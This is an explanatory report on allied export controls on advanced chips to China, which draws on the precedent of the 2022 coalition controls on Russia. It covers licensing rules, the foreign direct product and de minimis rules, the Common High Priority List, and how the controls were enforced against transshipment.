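# Allied export controls on advanced chips and the precedent of the Russia sanctions

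## How export controls on chips work

The United States restricts exports to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply many of those machines and components, in some cases without an American competitor, so the effect of the US restrictions depends on what other governments do. Some have adopted similar but usually narrower rules, and some have refused. Officials and scholars who want these governments to act together often take as their model the coalition of economies that cut off chip exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

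An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The exporter's application describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials decide case by case whether to grant the licence. Most of the controls on chips cover dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

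Companies can still export controlled goods if they get a licence, so much depends on how officials review applications. US officials have generally reviewed applications to sell controlled chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban in practice, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of export control laws by a Washington think tank. Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking machines carried no such presumption. Two governments can therefore require licences for the same machine but approve very different numbers of exports.

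### Items, buyers and uses

A government can attach the licence requirement to an item, a buyer or a use. To control items, it publishes a list of technical specifications, and any product that meets one of them needs a licence. The US list is the Commerce Control List, maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An exporter can check a product against the list without knowing much about the customer, but manufacturers can design products to fall outside the specifications. After BIS first listed AI chips in October 2022, the US chip designer Nvidia sold China slightly slower models. BIS judged these nearly as good for training AI and widened the specifications a year later.

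The United States controls exports by buyer mainly through the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes its targets as those that US officials believe are involved, or could become involved, in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy. In 2018 a listing made Fujian Jinhua the first Chinese chip manufacturer to lose access to US chipmaking equipment, and the company nearly went out of business, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), congressional testimony by McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who favours tighter controls. A listed buyer can evade the control by using an unlisted one as a front. For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial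 firms, and CSIS found that shell companies then supplied the military indirectly.

The EU's export control law has no counterpart to the Entity List, so the EU restricts particular buyers through sanctions. On 25 November 2026, it imposed such restrictions on 15 Russian entities (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). The Council also removed from its sanctions list one organisation that had given assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

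Control by use covers goods meant for a purpose the government wants to prevent, even if they appear on no list. The traditional purposes are weapons of mass destruction and certain military applications, and US allies have largely kept to these. In October 2022 the United States added the production of advanced chips in China. An unlisted component bound for an advanced Chinese chip factory may therefore need a licence when exported from the United States but not from Japan.

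### Who makes the parts of an AI chip

US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips, but other companies manufacture them, mainly in Taiwan. To run at full speed, the processor needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, beside it. South Korean companies are the leading suppliers of this memory. The factories depend on chipmaking equipment. According to McGuire, five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for this equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

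The tightest chokepoint in the chip supply chain is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML makes machines for the newest and finest method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. To make advanced chips, China needs advanced machines for the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and only Dutch and Japanese companies make them. Japan is also an important source of the specialised chemicals used to make chips. China's own equipment industry is far behind. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a Chinese factory with only domestic machines could probably produce chips of the 90-nanometre generation, which went on sale in 2004.

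If one country restricts its exports alone, a foreign competitor can take the sale. According to McGuire's testimony, this happened at several advanced Chinese factories, where allied firms supplied equipment that American firms could not. A company can also avoid its own government's export controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because the rules applied to goods leaving Japan.

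Joining the controls also costs some allies more than others. The political scientist Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that many Japanese firms rely heavily on Chinese customers, and that some policymakers in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation. Park argues that Washington must offset some of these costs if it wants allied controls to last. The United States also has leverage, because the advanced machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only US firms make.

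### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, is the standing forum for agreeing on what to control. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Western export control body of the Cold War. Its members agree on one list of dual-use items and another of munitions. The lists have no direct legal force, so each member has to enact them in its own law.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's rules, each member also decides alone whether to approve a particular export. If the Dutch government licenses the sale of a listed machine to China, no other member can veto it. Members report some of their approvals and refusals to one another every six months.

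Russia cannot control whether the Netherlands exports a machine, but it can stop the group from adding a new technology to the common list, because Russia is a member and changes require consensus. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted their own controls on the same items. Russia has also blocked new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

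The group has other problems besides Russian obstruction. Its members normally meet once a year to make decisions, and CSIS estimates that adding a new item to the list can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state, so the group could not adopt a control on China alone. Neither China nor Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is a member.

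The Wassenaar Arrangement's most recent completed meeting ended on 4 December 2025. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes changes to the control list entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but none for AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The next meeting was due in December 2026. Like-minded members have tried to agree on controls informally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". This avoids the Russian veto, but each government still writes its own rule and chooses when it takes effect.

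### How US law applies to goods made abroad

The United States can also deal with foreign suppliers by claiming jurisdiction over their products. Under US rules, a company first works out whether the regulations cover its product, and then whether the sale needs a licence. The regulations cover all goods in the United States and all goods of US origin anywhere in the world. Two further rules extend them to goods made in other countries.

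The de minimis rule depends on how much American content a product contains. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, the manufacturer classifies each US-origin part in its product and identifies those that would themselves need a licence for the country of destination. It then divides the value of this "controlled" content by the value of the finished product. If the result is above the threshold, the product falls under US jurisdiction.

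The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, as it stood on 17 August 2026, sets the usual threshold for US content at 25 per cent, which applies to China. For a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 per cent. Some products have no threshold, so any amount of the relevant US content is enough. Since December 2024 this has applied to certain advanced chipmaking machines going to China if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type.

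One of these zero thresholds also gives allies a reason to adopt their own controls. It covers a type of lithography machine used to make advanced chips, and it does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024, according to a footnote in the regulation.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, and the value of its American parts is irrelevant. BIS has issued several versions, for different products and targets, but they work in broadly the same way:

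1. The manufacturer checks whether the product results directly from specified US technology or software. A product also qualifies if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment results from such technology, even if the factory and the equipment are both outside the United States.
2. The manufacturer checks the destination, buyer or use, depending on the version. Many versions apply only if the company knows that the product is going to the restricted country or organisation.
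3. If both conditions hold, the product falls under US jurisdiction, and the company looks up whether the sale needs a licence.

Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so almost any advanced chip can meet the rule's first condition. The second condition determines how far each version of the rule extends. In 2020 BIS used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, extending US controls to any firm in any country that used US technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. CSIS found that no US ally has a comparable power.

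Suppose a European company sells a chipmaking machine to a factory in China for $10 million, and $1 million of that is controlled US content. That 10 per cent share is below the 25 per cent threshold, so the machine stays outside US jurisdiction and the company needs only whatever licence its own government requires. The machine would fall under US jurisdiction if the controlled US content were worth more than $2.5 million.

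Suppose the machine is one of the advanced types with a zero threshold. If its American parts include a single chip of a listed type, US jurisdiction applies and the 10 per cent figure no longer matters. The company could then reduce the machine's US content to zero by replacing every American part, including the chips.

A redesign can get a machine under a content threshold, but the foreign direct product rule is much harder to escape because the whole chip industry uses US tools. The version for chipmaking equipment covers a listed machine if US technology was used to produce it or if it contains a chip from a factory that runs on American-designed equipment, so a controller chip from Taiwan could be enough to bring the machine under the rule.

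Whether the European company then needs a US licence depends on where it ships from. The United States has exempted key allies from these rules on foreign-made equipment, and in November 2025 McGuire urged Congress to suspend the exemptions until the allies matched US controls. The exemptions reflect a recurring choice in US dealings with allies between persuading a government to restrict its own companies and regulating those companies from Washington.

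### Who decides

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the dual-use rules and chairs a process that includes the Defense Department and other agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves changes to the Entity List. The EU has a common list of dual-use items, but its member states issue the licences. Article 9 of the EU regulation also allows a member state to control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used this power in June 2023 to control chipmaking machines. The UK has its own list, and its Export Control Joint Unit handles licensing. The unit also issues open general licences, which are standing permissions for defined kinds of export. Mr. Sanctions' *September 10,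 2026* (2026) reproduces a notice about such licences for defence projects with partner countries.

### The US controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced controls on China that combined all of these methods. It put high-performance AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines on the Commerce Control List. It required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and to Chinese factories that made chips above a certain level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets that level for three kinds of chip:

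- logic chips, which carry out calculations, with advanced transistor designs of 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories of this kind faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would review applications for factories owned by multinational companies case by case. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they handled no American goods. Two new foreign direct product rules, for advanced computing and supercomputers, extended the controls to products made abroad. Without such a rule, a manufacturer in Taiwan could have shipped AI chips directly to China without a US licence. BIS also widened an existing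 foreign direct product rule to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

The official justification was mainly military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the main rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons (including nuclear ones), speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS gave a broader reason less than a week later, at a public briefing on 13 October. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), it linked the controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

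An allied government whose legal system is built around preventing weapons proliferation can justify controls on weapons-related technology more easily than controls meant to hold back another country's chip industry. BIS connected the two by arguing that support for advanced chip production in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS notes that allied governments have not adopted that reading and do not restrict their citizens' services to Chinese chip factories on that basis.

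BIS widened the controls on chips and machines in 2023 and 2024, but policy on chips has since partly loosened. In January 2026 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Two months earlier, it had reportedly refused a licence for the B30, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. As of 2 December 2026, the Congressional Research Service lists some advanced chips, under licence, and certain chipmaking equipment among the products that Chinese buyers can still purchase.

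BIS had consulted allies before the October 2022 announcement, but it acted alone. In the rule, BIS described the new control on AI chips as unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted one of its own. A US official told Reuters at the time that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join.

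## The coalition that restricted exports to Russia in 2022

Eight months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted alone against China, it restricted exports to Russia together with much of the industrialised world. The US rule took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and exempted 32 countries that had promised similar controls. The group became known as the Global Export Control Coalition and had 39 members in June 2026, counting the United States. In BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024), the export control agencies of the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States described their effort as broader and faster than any before it.

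### Talks before the invasion

American and European officials set up a working group on export controls in autumn 2021, before the crisis began, under the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for economic coordination. At a public event that October, companies said they preferred controls shared by several countries to purely American ones. They also complained that the reach of US controls into Europe discouraged European companies from working with American partners. Rozman Kendler (2022), a senior BIS official who took part in the negotiations, said in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that BIS later designed its exemption for partner countries with the companies' comments in mind.

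In February 2022, BIS and Treasury officials travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin. Matthew Borman, another BIS official, spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining points. BIS negotiated remotely with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, an Associated Press report, Boak (2022) writes that European governments hesitated over some of the proposed bans, which would cost their companies several billion dollars a year in sales. When the talks stalled, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called her counterparts and warned them that they would not want to be holdouts once Ukrainians were dying. All of them agreed before the invasion began.

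That account comes mainly from US officials, but the Europeans had also taken some initiative. EU leaders had threatened Russia with severe consequences in December 2021. Boak reports that EU members had been consulting for months, and that an EU diplomat called an export ban a possible penalty as early as January.

### The US rule of 24 February

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a licence for everything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, including electronics, computers, telecommunications, lasers and aerospace. Many of these goods, such as parts for civil aircraft, had not needed a licence for Russia before. BIS adopted a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial, but reviewed some applications case by case, including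 those for flight safety, humanitarian needs and Western-owned subsidiaries in Russia.

BIS also wrote two foreign direct product rules for Russia. It had used such rules against particular companies, including Huawei, but never against a whole country.

The whole-country rule applies only if the US technology or software behind the product or the factory's equipment belongs to the seven categories. The exporter must also know that the product is going to Russia, or that someone will use it to make a listed part or machine in Russia or for Russia. A chipmaker that sends chips to an assembler in a third country therefore needs a US licence for that shipment too, if it knows the finished device will end up in Russia. The rule does not cover ordinary products that are not on the Commerce Control List.

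The military rule applied at first to 49 Russian organisations that BIS had marked on the Entity List as military end users. It is wider because the US technology can come from any of the ten categories, and because it covers products that are not on the Commerce Control List, with narrow exceptions such as food and medicine. BIS refuses every licence application under it. In March 2022, for example, a foreign factory could still sell an ordinary commercial component to a Russian appliance maker, but not to a listed Russian missile manufacturer.

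BIS expected the whole-country rule to produce about 2,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with 350 from the new requirement for goods already under US jurisdiction. In early March 2022 the United States and the EU extended their controls to Belarus. *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, in the US government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), shows that both foreign direct product rules were still in force on 20 July 2026. By then the licence requirement covered the entire Commerce Control List as well as many industrial goods, luxury goods and some business software.

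### The matching rules in the EU and the UK

The EU adopted its measures on 25 February 2022, and they applied from the next day. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) amended an existing sanctions law, Regulation 833/2014, which the EU had passed after Russia seized Crimea.

Since 2014 that law had banned exports of dual-use items to Russian military users. The amended Article 2 extended the ban to all users in Russia. A new version of Article 2a also banned exports of the "advanced technology" listed in Annex VII, which covers electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, lasers and marine equipment. Annex VII corresponds to 52 entries on the Commerce Control List that the United States had until then controlled alone. Rozman Kendler said the other partners adopted the same list.

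The EU measures prohibit exports rather than requiring licences for them, but they allow two kinds of exception. Some exports, including medical goods, software updates and consumer devices such as phones, need no approval under the sanctions law. Others, including equipment for civilian telecommunications networks and goods for Russian subsidiaries of EU companies, need approval from the authorities of the exporter's member state. Neither kind of exception covers goods for military use.

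The UK's amended regulations came into force on 1 March 2022. They banned dual-use exports to Russia regardless of the user and added a category of "critical-industry" goods. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations* (2022), dual-use items had made up 11.8 per cent of British goods exports to Russia in 2021. The government held no public consultation on the changes.

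### The exemption for partner countries

The US rule lists the countries that BIS judges to be committed to "substantially similar" controls on Russia. Exports from these countries do not need a US licence under either of the two foreign direct product rules, so a government that restricts its own companies' sales to Russia frees them from US regulation of the same sales.

Suppose a company in Germany and a company in Malaysia make the same simple processor, both in factories with American equipment. Germany has been on the list of exempted countries since the first day, and Malaysia is not on it. A civilian electronics distributor in Russia orders the chip from each company. Both the US list and the EU's Annex VII cover this type of chip.

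The Malaysian company needs a US licence, even if Malaysian law allows the sale, because its factory uses American equipment and it knows that the chips are going to Russia. BIS will refuse to grant one. If the company ships anyway, it risks US penalties and being added to the Entity List, which could cut it off from American suppliers.

The German company doesn't need a US licence or have to work out which of its machines depend on US technology. But EU law bans the sale, so the distributor gets no chips from Germany either. The exemption matters most in borderline cases, such as a sale to the Russian subsidiary of a French company, which the German authorities could approve without asking BIS.

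The exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from, not on who owns the company. If the German company shipped the chips from a warehouse in Malaysia, the US rule would apply again. The EU ban would also apply, because it binds companies incorporated in the EU wherever they act. The ban would not cover a separate Malaysian subsidiary, as the European Commission explains in *Frequently Asked Questions on export-related restrictions* (2022), so only the US rule would restrict that sale. The exemption also does not cover goods made in the United States, so a German distributor still needs a US licence to resell American-made chips to Russia.

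Partners receive a similar concession under the de minimis rule, which counts the US content of foreign-made products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that parts on the lowest tier of the Commerce Control List do not count towards the threshold when the product is shipped from an exempted country. For example, a $1,000 navigation device containing $300 of such parts falls under US jurisdiction if it is shipped to Russia from Malaysia, because its US content of 30 per cent is above the 25 per cent threshold. If the same device is shipped from Germany, its US content counts as zero.

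The EU created a counterpart, "partner country" status, for states with substantially equivalent controls. The United States had this status from 26 February 2022. Member states can approve exports to the Russian subsidiaries of partner-country companies on the same terms as exports to those of EU companies.

The US claim to regulate goods made abroad is contested. A 2026 legal comment, *Out of Control*, traces the foreign direct product rule to 1959 and argues that its expansion is increasingly in tension with international law. The exemption spared partners the practical effects of the US claim, but Washington did not give up the claim itself. BIS decides which countries are exempt, and whether fully or partially. It used the same kind of exemption in its December 2024 controls on chipmaking equipment for China.

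### How the coalition grew

The first 32 exempted countries were the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the UK. BIS accepted a commitment to adopt controls, even if a country did not yet have them in place.

South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, although it is one of the world's largest chip producers. Its major exporters use US technology and software and feared they would need US licences for sales to Russia (The Korea Times, 2022). Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo flew to Washington and reached an agreement on 3 March, and BIS added South Korea to the list the next day. According to Lee (2022), the South Korean government was to begin its own additional controls after the US decision. This is the clearest case of the exemption giving a government a reason to join. Most other governments in the coalition had settled their position before the US rule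 existed.

On 30 March 2022 Rozman Kendler counted 34 countries in the coalition, including the United States. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined on 8 April. Taiwan was not added to the list until 27 February 2023, so until then the US rules applied in full to exports from Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had left the Russian market by the end of March 2022, which deprived Russia of its Elbrus processors.

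The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*, last updated on 26 November 2024, lists 38 economies, all fully exempt. A June 2026 copy on CustomsMobile lists the same 38. Including the United States, the total is 39.

China and Turkey never joined the coalition. Turkey's customs union with the EU does not oblige it to adopt EU sanctions, which are a matter of foreign policy rather than trade policy.

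### The Common High Priority List

The coalition's controls soon covered thousands of products, most of which had little to do with weapons. The United States, the EU, the UK and Japan drew up a much shorter list to tell companies and customs officers what to watch for. They based it on electronic and mechanical parts recovered from Russian weapons on the battlefield, which they grouped by customs code. The Kalibr cruise missile was one of the weapons that contained such parts, according to the EU's explanation, reposted in Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*.

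The list grew in stages. In May 2023 BIS published guidance on nine codes for the most critical electronics, and the UK first published its version of the common list on 30 May. The partners added seven codes in September 2023, including bearings for heavy vehicles and antennae for navigation systems, which brought the total to 45, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023). Five codes for machine tools and their parts followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), dated 23 February 2024, has 50 codes in four tiers, two of them subdivided:

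| Tier | Goods | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips | 4 |
| 2 | Other electronics that Russia may partly make itself, such as capacitors and radio navigation equipment | 5 |
| 3.A | Electronic components with a wider range of suppliers, such as diodes and transistors | 16 |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other parts, such as bearings and telescopic sights | 9 |
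| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics, including chipmaking machines | 11 |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | 5 |

Chips are in the first tier because advanced precision-guided weapons need them, Russia cannot make them and few companies in the world can.

The partners chose customs codes because export control lists are hard to apply at a border. An official needs a data sheet and some expertise to check a product against technical specifications, while a customs declaration gives the product's code. The EU's Annex VII contained no customs codes, so in March 2022 the Commission published a table linking the annex's entries to codes. It warned that the table was not binding and that in most cases the descriptions of the entry and the code did not match perfectly.

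The Common High Priority List identifies goods by the first six digits of their Harmonized System codes, which are the same in every country that uses the system. A processor that leaves Germany under code 8542.31 should therefore arrive in Kazakhstan under the same number. Governments can compare different countries' trade statistics to look for diverted goods, and banks and freight companies can search invoices for the codes. Customs officers outside the coalition can use the list too. The UK has translated its version into Russian, Turkish, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin.

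The codes are also broad. Code 8542.31 covers all processors and controllers, from the chip in a washing machine to one for training AI models. A match is a reason to look more closely at a shipment, but it does not prove that the shipment is illegal. Each member's own law, not the list, imposes the ban or licence requirement.

BIS later wrote customs codes into the law. On 19 May 2023, in coordination with its partners, it extended its licence requirement to 1,224 groups of industrial goods, according to a legal note on JD Supra. They included everything in three chapters of the customs tariff, one of which covers machinery. An exporter could no longer avoid the US controls by showing that a machine fell below the technical specifications.

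### Why agreement came quickly

Officials who took part in the talks cite the invasion as the main reason for the agreement. Raimondo told Boak that the threat of an imminent attack led governments to agree, and to do so quickly. The controls also had a clear military purpose, so they fit within laws written to keep technology out of weapons.

After the invasion, the allies agreed on restricting chips but not energy, largely because of the difference in what the bans would cost them. Boak cites an estimate that the EU paid Russia more than €13.3 billion for oil, gas and coal in the first three weeks of the war. Germany and Italy depended heavily on these supplies, and in March 2022 the EU had not banned them, although the United States, which needed them less, had done so.

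The technology controls cost most members little. The UK government put the direct cost to British business at £278 million a year, roughly 0.01 per cent of UK economic output. According to Rozman Kendler, about 5 per cent of Russia's imports came from the United States and about half came from the coalition as a whole. The United States could therefore achieve little alone, but the coalition could cut off a large part of Russia's supply.

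Much of the legal work was also complete. The EU and the UK already had sanctions laws on Russia that they could amend within days. An EU sanctions regulation applies directly in all member states, so the 27 governments did not have to pass their own laws. The partners already shared the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar groups, so they did not need to negotiate a new list of dual-use items. Russia's veto over additions to the Wassenaar list did not stop the other members from using the existing list against it.

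Few of the conditions behind the 2022 controls on Russia hold for controls on China. Allied companies sell far more in China than they did in Russia, China has not attacked a neighbour on the scale of the war in Ukraine, and the EU had no comparable body of sanctions law on China to amend.

### Where the members' rules still differed

The partners' rules were similar enough to the American ones for BIS to exempt them, but they differed most in territorial reach. The United States regulated foreign companies that had never exported anything from American soil. EU sanctions "do not apply extraterritorially", according to the *Frequently Asked Questions on export-related restrictions*. They bind EU companies and citizens abroad, as the British rules bind UK persons abroad, but the EU did not claim jurisdiction over a product merely because a foreign factory had used European machines to make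 it.

The EU was more lenient than the US towards existing business. Member states could approve exports under contracts signed before 26 February 2022 if the company applied before 1 May. National authorities decided under their own law whether such a contract existed. The US rule did not include existing contracts among the categories of applications that BIS would review case by case.

The members also differed in how they treated military buyers. The US restrictions on listed Russian organisations covered nearly all goods under US jurisdiction. The EU's list of military buyers tightened the rules only for dual-use items and items in Annex VII. A company could still sell these buyers other products, unless another EU restriction applied or the authorities intervened because of a product's military use. Some other partners had their own lists of buyers, and some relied on financial sanctions.

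The EU rules also left a gap for components. The ban on an Annex VII chip did not cover an unlisted European product that contained it, unless the sale was a way around the rules. Under the US de minimis rule, a controlled American chip could bring the whole product under US jurisdiction.

The coalition faced practical obstacles to acting together as well as differences on paper. KSE Institute (2024), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, points out that the coalition countries lacked experience and institutional resources for controls on this scale. Within the EU, each member state was responsible for enforcing the common ban against its own companies.

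## How the coalition enforced its controls on Russia

The 2022 controls applied to companies in the coalition's economies, but Russian importers could often buy the same goods from traders elsewhere. Stopping these indirect sales became the coalition's main enforcement task, and its members worked on it together until the end of 2024. Since January 2025, the EU and the UK have kept adding measures, while the United States has done much less.

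### How controlled goods kept reaching Russia

Most of the goods reached Russia by transshipment, meaning that traders sent them through a third country to a buyer who could not lawfully receive them directly. These traders worked mainly in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the UAE and Central Asia, all outside the coalition, where reselling a Western chip to Russia usually breaks no local law. US rules may still cover the resale, but US officials have little power over a small company with no assets in the United States.

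Exporters lost track of the goods partly because of how companies trade chips. A manufacturer sells in bulk to distributors, who sell to smaller dealers, who may sell to one another before a chip reaches a factory. If a German distributor sells microcontrollers to a dealer in Istanbul, who resells them to a company that ships them to Moscow, the distributor sees only an ordinary Turkish order, and the manufacturer may not see the order at all.

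Some buyers also deliberately hid where sensitive goods were going. JD Supra's *G7 Announces Joint Initiative to Combat Russian Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* describes their use of front companies, many of them beyond the direct reach of G7 regulators. Such companies are cheap to replace, so in June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List. Any company using one of them would need a licence, whatever its name.

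### Joint guidance to companies

The Common High Priority List identified goods that exporters should watch. On 26 September 2023, BIS announced that five governments were also publishing advice on which buyers needed scrutiny. The governments asked companies and universities to look for unusual import patterns outside the coalition, such as a company that bought none of the listed goods before the invasion but began buying them soon afterwards.

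BIS went further two days later, advising exporters of the highest-priority goods to get written assurances from customers outside the coalition that they would comply with US controls (*Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Best Practice Guidance*, 2023). In July 2024 it also recommended checking buyers against a database run by the Trade Integrity Project. The database lists companies in third countries that have sent high-priority goods to Russia since the invasion, according to WTTL's *Export Diversion Risk Guidance from BIS*.

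The G7 issued its own guidance at a meeting in Brussels in September 2024, bringing Japan and the EU into the effort. GovConExec's *Joint G7 Guidance Seeks to Foil Russian Evasion Tactics on Export Curbs* attributes the document to a G7 sub-working group on export control enforcement.

These advisory documents impose no new duties, but they can affect a company's liability. Where a US rule depends on what the exporter knows, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A company that ignored a published warning sign will therefore find it harder to claim it did not know.

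### Cooperation between agencies

The five governments behind the 2023 guidance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) set up the Export Enforcement Five, or E5, on 28 June 2023, according to BIS's *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023). They agreed to close gaps in enforcement and run joint investigations. The E5 is a political arrangement with no powers of its own, so any seizure or prosecution takes place under one member's national law.

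In their *Joint Statement on the Second Annual Export Enforcement Five Conference* (2024), the partners reported that they exchanged intelligence and told one another about additions to their sanctions lists and the Entity List. They credited this cooperation with seizures of goods that Russia or its front companies were trying to buy, but gave no figures.

The G7 has a parallel body, the Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, which its leaders announced in February 2023. Senior officials at one meeting reviewed the countries through which evasion might be taking place and set shared priorities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *G7 Enforcement Coordination Mechanism Deputies Meeting*. The sub-working group that wrote the 2024 guidance handles export controls. Although South Korea and Taiwan are important chip producers, they belong to neither the G7 nor the E5.

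Coalition governments also sent officials to the transit countries. David O'Sullivan became the EU's special envoy for sanctions in January 2023. American, British and EU officials sometimes travelled together, as they did to the UAE in September 2023. The officials asked these countries to stop a short list of military-relevant goods from passing through to Russia, rather than to adopt the sanctions themselves, which would have been a much larger demand.

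The visits worked better when officials could make a specific threat. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), talks with third countries made some proposed EU listings unnecessary. In April 2026 the EU also lifted its restrictions on five financial institutions that had changed their conduct.

### Measures against intermediaries

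When persuasion failed, governments restricted the foreign companies that supplied Russia. The United States used the Entity List and Treasury sanctions. The EU has two lists. Annex IV, its list of military buyers, restricts only sales of dual-use items and advanced technology. The asset-freeze list is more severe, because EU companies may not provide money or economic resources to anyone on it.

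Companies outside Russia make up a large share of the additions to Annex IV. They accounted for 12 of the 32 additions in December 2024, according to EU Reporter's *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia for its continued illegal war* (2024), and 11 of the 26 in July 2025, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU adopts 18th sanctions package against Russia*. In April 2026, 28 of the 60 additions were outside Russia, in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the UAE and Thailand. The EU added another 51 companies on 23 July 2026. Some of the foreign companies in that group had helped Russia get around restrictions on microelectronics and semiconductor processing equipment, according to *21st package of sanctions* from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

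A listing stops sales only to the named company, and its owners can open another. It can also provoke retaliation. After the EU listed about 27 Chinese and Hong Kong organisations in April 2026, China put seven European defence companies on its own export control list within a day, The Next Web reported. The EU's defence industry depends on Chinese rare earth magnets, so the retaliation was a credible form of pressure.

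On 15 June 2026 the EU created an exception that let European companies wind down their dealings with Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic Technology, a Chinese chip company under EU sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts “Mini” Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026). Ending those dealings immediately would presumably have disrupted the companies' supplies.

The United States also pressured the banks that handled the payments. Under Executive Order 14114 of 22 December 2023, the Treasury can cut a foreign bank off from the US financial system if it handles a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that base to include everyone already under its main Russia sanctions. The order applies even to banks with no branch in the United States. Most international banks need access to dollars, and during 2024 many in China,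 Turkey and the UAE delayed or refused Russian payments.

Russian importers then turned to payment agents, companies outside the banking system that pay foreign suppliers on their behalf. Some agents use "netting", which offsets debts owed in each direction so that no money has to cross the Russian border. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, adopted on 23 April 2026, prohibits EU companies from dealing with agents that the EU has identified as providing such services.

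The EU has continued to sanction those working at different points in the supply chain. On 15 October 2026 it sanctioned three people and nine organisations for circumvention (Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026)). They included a Russian customs broker, two trading firms in Turkey and a payment agent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion* (2026).

### The EU's re-export clause

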